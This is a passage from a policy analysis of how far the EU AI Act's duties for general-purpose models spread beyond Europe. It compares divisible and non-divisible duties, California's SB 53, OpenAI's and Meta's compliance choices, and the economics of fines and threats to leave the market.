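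"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" turns Bradford's last condition into a comparison of costs. The result depends on how early in development the European version has to diverge from the one sold elsewhere. Tesla could limit its driver assistance in Europe with a software update, so keeping two versions was cheap. A rule that changes the training data requires "early forking", which means building and maintaining two products almost from the start.

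Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was plausible for general-purpose models but were unsure, partly because the draft Act did not regulate these models directly, though the final Act does. They were also unsure whether companies could comply by adjusting a finished model instead of changing how they train it. The answer depends on which of the Act's duties a company is trying to meet.

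### Four conditions that models meet unevenly

General-purpose models fit the market-size condition well, since the large American developers all sell in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung expect worldwide compliance to be easier in a market with a few multinational companies, because competitors can accept the same costs together. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied an earlier EU code on online hate speech worldwide. Most leading developers have also signed the Code of Practice.

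A provider also cannot escape its duties by moving a laboratory or an office out of Europe, because the duties depend on where it offers its model. It can still delay a European release, though.

Regulatory capacity is weaker because the AI Office is short of staff. The think tank interface's *From Code to Compliance* argues that the Code's potential impact beyond Europe depends on the AI Office's ability to put it into practice.

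The EU's rules are no longer the only strict ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A note from the law firm Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two laws together.

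The EU still demands more than California on copyright and threatens larger penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. But California is stricter about public disclosure. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter article by nomadsvagabonds, notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety protocols, while the EU Code mostly asks them to inform regulators and customers.

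### Which duties a provider can confine to Europe

Divisibility varies most from one duty to another.

| Duty | Can a provider confine it to Europe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model's risks | Hardly | The results describe the model wherever people use it |
| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly | A thief can use a copy from any data centre |
| Follow a copyright policy for training data | Hardly | The policy affects data collection, before training |
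| Publish a training summary | Partly | Anyone can read it, but only models on the EU market need one |
| Decide on release and safeguards | Partly | Release dates and filters can differ by country |
| Keep documents for the AI Office | Easily | Nobody else has to receive them |
| Appoint an EU representative | Easily | The role exists only in the EU |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Easily | Other authorities have their own reporting rules |

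A provider can limit some safeguards to Europe more easily than it can limit the risk evaluation that led to them. If a test shows that a model is good at planning cyberattacks, the provider can add a filter for European accounts only. It would have to defend this double standard to its other customers, but the technical work would be small. Removing dangerous material from the training data, however, would change the model for everyone.

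Copyright is the hardest duty to limit to Europe. A developer that drops a data source to comply with its European copyright policy loses that source in every market, unless it pays to train a separate model without it for Europe.

Bradford's theory therefore predicts a strong Brussels effect on copyright. But non-divisibility also makes the European rule more expensive, because the provider bears the cost in all its markets. The provider then has more reason to resist the rule, interpret it narrowly or stay out of the EU. xAI, for example, refused to sign the Code's copyright chapter.

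The public training summary is easier to confine to Europe, because a provider can limit it to the models it sells there. Once it is published, though, lawyers and researchers anywhere can use it. California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026, so some disclosure would have happened without the EU. But a summary that follows the Commission's template is clearly a response to the EU.

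### Why it matters when a provider complies

EU duties that apply early in development tend to affect users outside Europe too. If a company excludes certain websites before it trains a model, it cannot add them back later for American users without more training. If it delays a release everywhere to finish a European risk assessment, customers outside Europe also get an assessed model.

When a provider meets a duty only after a request, it can limit the effects to the EU. The more than 30 companies that the AI Office wrote to in August 2026 could answer without changing anything for customers elsewhere. If the Office later orders a safeguard, a provider may be able to switch it on only in the EU.

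So far the AI Office has used its powers mainly to ask questions about existing models. Its influence outside Europe depends more on what providers expect when they plan their next models. A late fine can still make a company complete its European paperwork, but it cannot change what a trained model has learned. Slow enforcement may therefore weaken the EU's influence more abroad than at home.

Frequent releases work in the EU's favour. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies that replace their products often to keep fewer separate versions, and large developers replace their models within months. Each new model also lets the company build in European requirements from the start. Providers can't do this for models with a grace period until August 2027, and will mostly be documenting decisions they made years earlier.

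### One framework for several laws

OpenAI has partly chosen worldwide compliance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety and security framework under the EU Code. It applies the same risk tiers, evaluations and security measures to models covered by either law.

California's SB 53 explains much of this as well as a Brussels effect does. The framework's threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, closely follows that law. OpenAI's own policy explains much of the rest. The company has had a Preparedness Framework for testing dangerous capabilities since 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and it said when announcing the new document that the older one remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). If the EU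 repealed its safety duties, OpenAI would probably keep most of these practices.

One of the framework's four risk categories, harmful manipulation, is harder to explain without the EU. It covers uses such as election interference. The EU Code requires signatories to consider this risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it, and in April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. The category is now back in a framework that is not limited to European users.

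This may not change much in practice. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

In August 2025, OpenAI also asked California, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that companies already complying with EU rules would lobby other governments for similar ones, so that local competitors would face the same costs. OpenAI's aim seems to have been slightly different, since its proposal would mainly have spared it a second set of duties.

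California adopted SB 53 the following month. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing a federal law that would take the same approach as state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*. OpenAI now has a domestic reason to keep one set of practices, whatever the EU does.

### Rules that apply only in Europe

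The same OpenAI framework also contains measures that apply only in Europe. For its most capable models that are subject to the AI Act, the company will decide every six months whether to update the safety report that the Code requires. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of these models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI investigates incidents through a single process and then checks which laws require a report.

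This division fits the table above well. OpenAI shares the technical work across markets and confines the legal responsibilities and some of the reporting to Europe. But the framework is OpenAI's own description of its practices, and outsiders cannot easily check whether Europeans get the same model as everyone else. When journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment, according to Cornelißen.

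Companies can keep European products separate for a long time when only the features differ and the model is the same. In March 2025, Meta launched its AI assistant in 41 European countries with only a chat function, in six languages, and said it had not trained the assistant on data from EU users. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, attributes the limits to a long dispute with privacy regulators, so this example is evidence more about data protection law than about the AI Act.

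### Keeping a model out of the EU

In 2024 Meta also announced that it would not release future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta wanted to avoid penalties under privacy law and that its text-only Llama 3.1 models stayed available there. The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not license its multimodal models to individuals or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that contained them.

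Meta's terms restrict who can build with the model but allow Europeans to use the result. That exception could matter under the AI Act, because the original developer avoids counting as the provider only if it clearly excludes EU use, and Meta's exclusion may not be clear enough.

A company may launch later in Europe for reasons other than avoiding the AI Act. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse launched in the United States in September 2026. Companies often launch at home first, and Meta has since told the Commission about its plans for an EU release. Privacy law may also delay launches. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported in July on research that attributed the slower arrival of language models to those rules.

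The Act may also apply to a model that a company keeps in-house, since the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models never released publicly, and notes that an internal research model played the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

### What a fine on worldwide turnover changes

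The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, but this gives companies a reason to comply everywhere only if one that complies fully in Europe and nowhere else could still be fined.

Let *v* be the cost of applying the European measures in other markets, including any lost sales, and *d* the cost of maintaining a separate European version. Let *q* be the chance that keeping two versions leads to a breach in the EU, for example because European customers get the wrong one, and *F* the resulting fine. Worldwide compliance is cheaper if:

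*v* < *d* + *qF*

If the company can separate its markets perfectly, *q* is zero and the fine does not affect the comparison. The Commission cannot fine a company for using a weaker safeguard only in the United States, however large its American revenue. Calculating fines on worldwide revenue therefore mainly makes a European breach more expensive. It encourages worldwide compliance only through the risk that the company will mix up the versions.

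That risk is usually small for models that companies run on their own servers. Siegmann and Anderljung expect providers to identify European customers fairly cheaply, for instance by their internet addresses. For the company in the earlier example, with worldwide turnover of €40 billion and a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, a 1% risk would add at most €12 million to the cost of keeping two versions. Open-weight models are harder to separate by region because anyone can copy them across borders.

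The worldwide basis also weighs most heavily on companies that earn little in Europe:

| Share of turnover from the EU | Maximum fine as a share of EU turnover |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% |

These companies have the strongest financial reason to avoid a breach, but they can avoid one by leaving the EU instead of complying.

### The threat to leave as a bargaining tool

The Commission's most severe measure is to take a model off the EU market, which gives it little leverage over a provider that is prepared to leave anyway. Removing the model would also hurt European businesses that rely on it, and they might press the Commission to settle.

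A provider with a large European business would struggle to make such a threat credible. If the example company earns a 20% profit margin on its €6 billion of EU sales, leaving would cost it €1.2 billion a year in profit, as much as the maximum fine and far more than the published estimates of compliance costs. If only 5% of its turnover came from the EU, leaving would cost it €400 million a year, and the maximum fine would equal three years of European profit.

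A company risks less by threatening to leave the EU while a law is still under negotiation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since signed the Code and made its Irish company responsible for complying with it, which makes a new threat to leave less believable.

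A threat to withhold one model from Europe is more credible than a threat to leave altogether, because the provider loses fewer sales, keeps its other products there and can change its mind. Meta's decisions on Llama show that a large company will withhold a model, though Meta did so over privacy law. Meta also reacted quickly in 2025 when Commissioner Virkkunen promised to ease the EU's AI rules, according to *European regulators move to relax some AI Act rules*. If providers expect concessions, withholding a model for a few months can be a way to seek them without losing much revenue.

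The Commission still has some leverage against this tactic. Leaving the market does not cancel a fine for an earlier breach, although the Commission might struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in Europe. Competitors also limit what a provider can demand, because customers can switch if another company offers a similar model. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), by the software company Unless, argues that businesses should now choose a model the way they choose any other supplier. A single provider gains less by threatening to leave when more European businesses have a second supplier ready.
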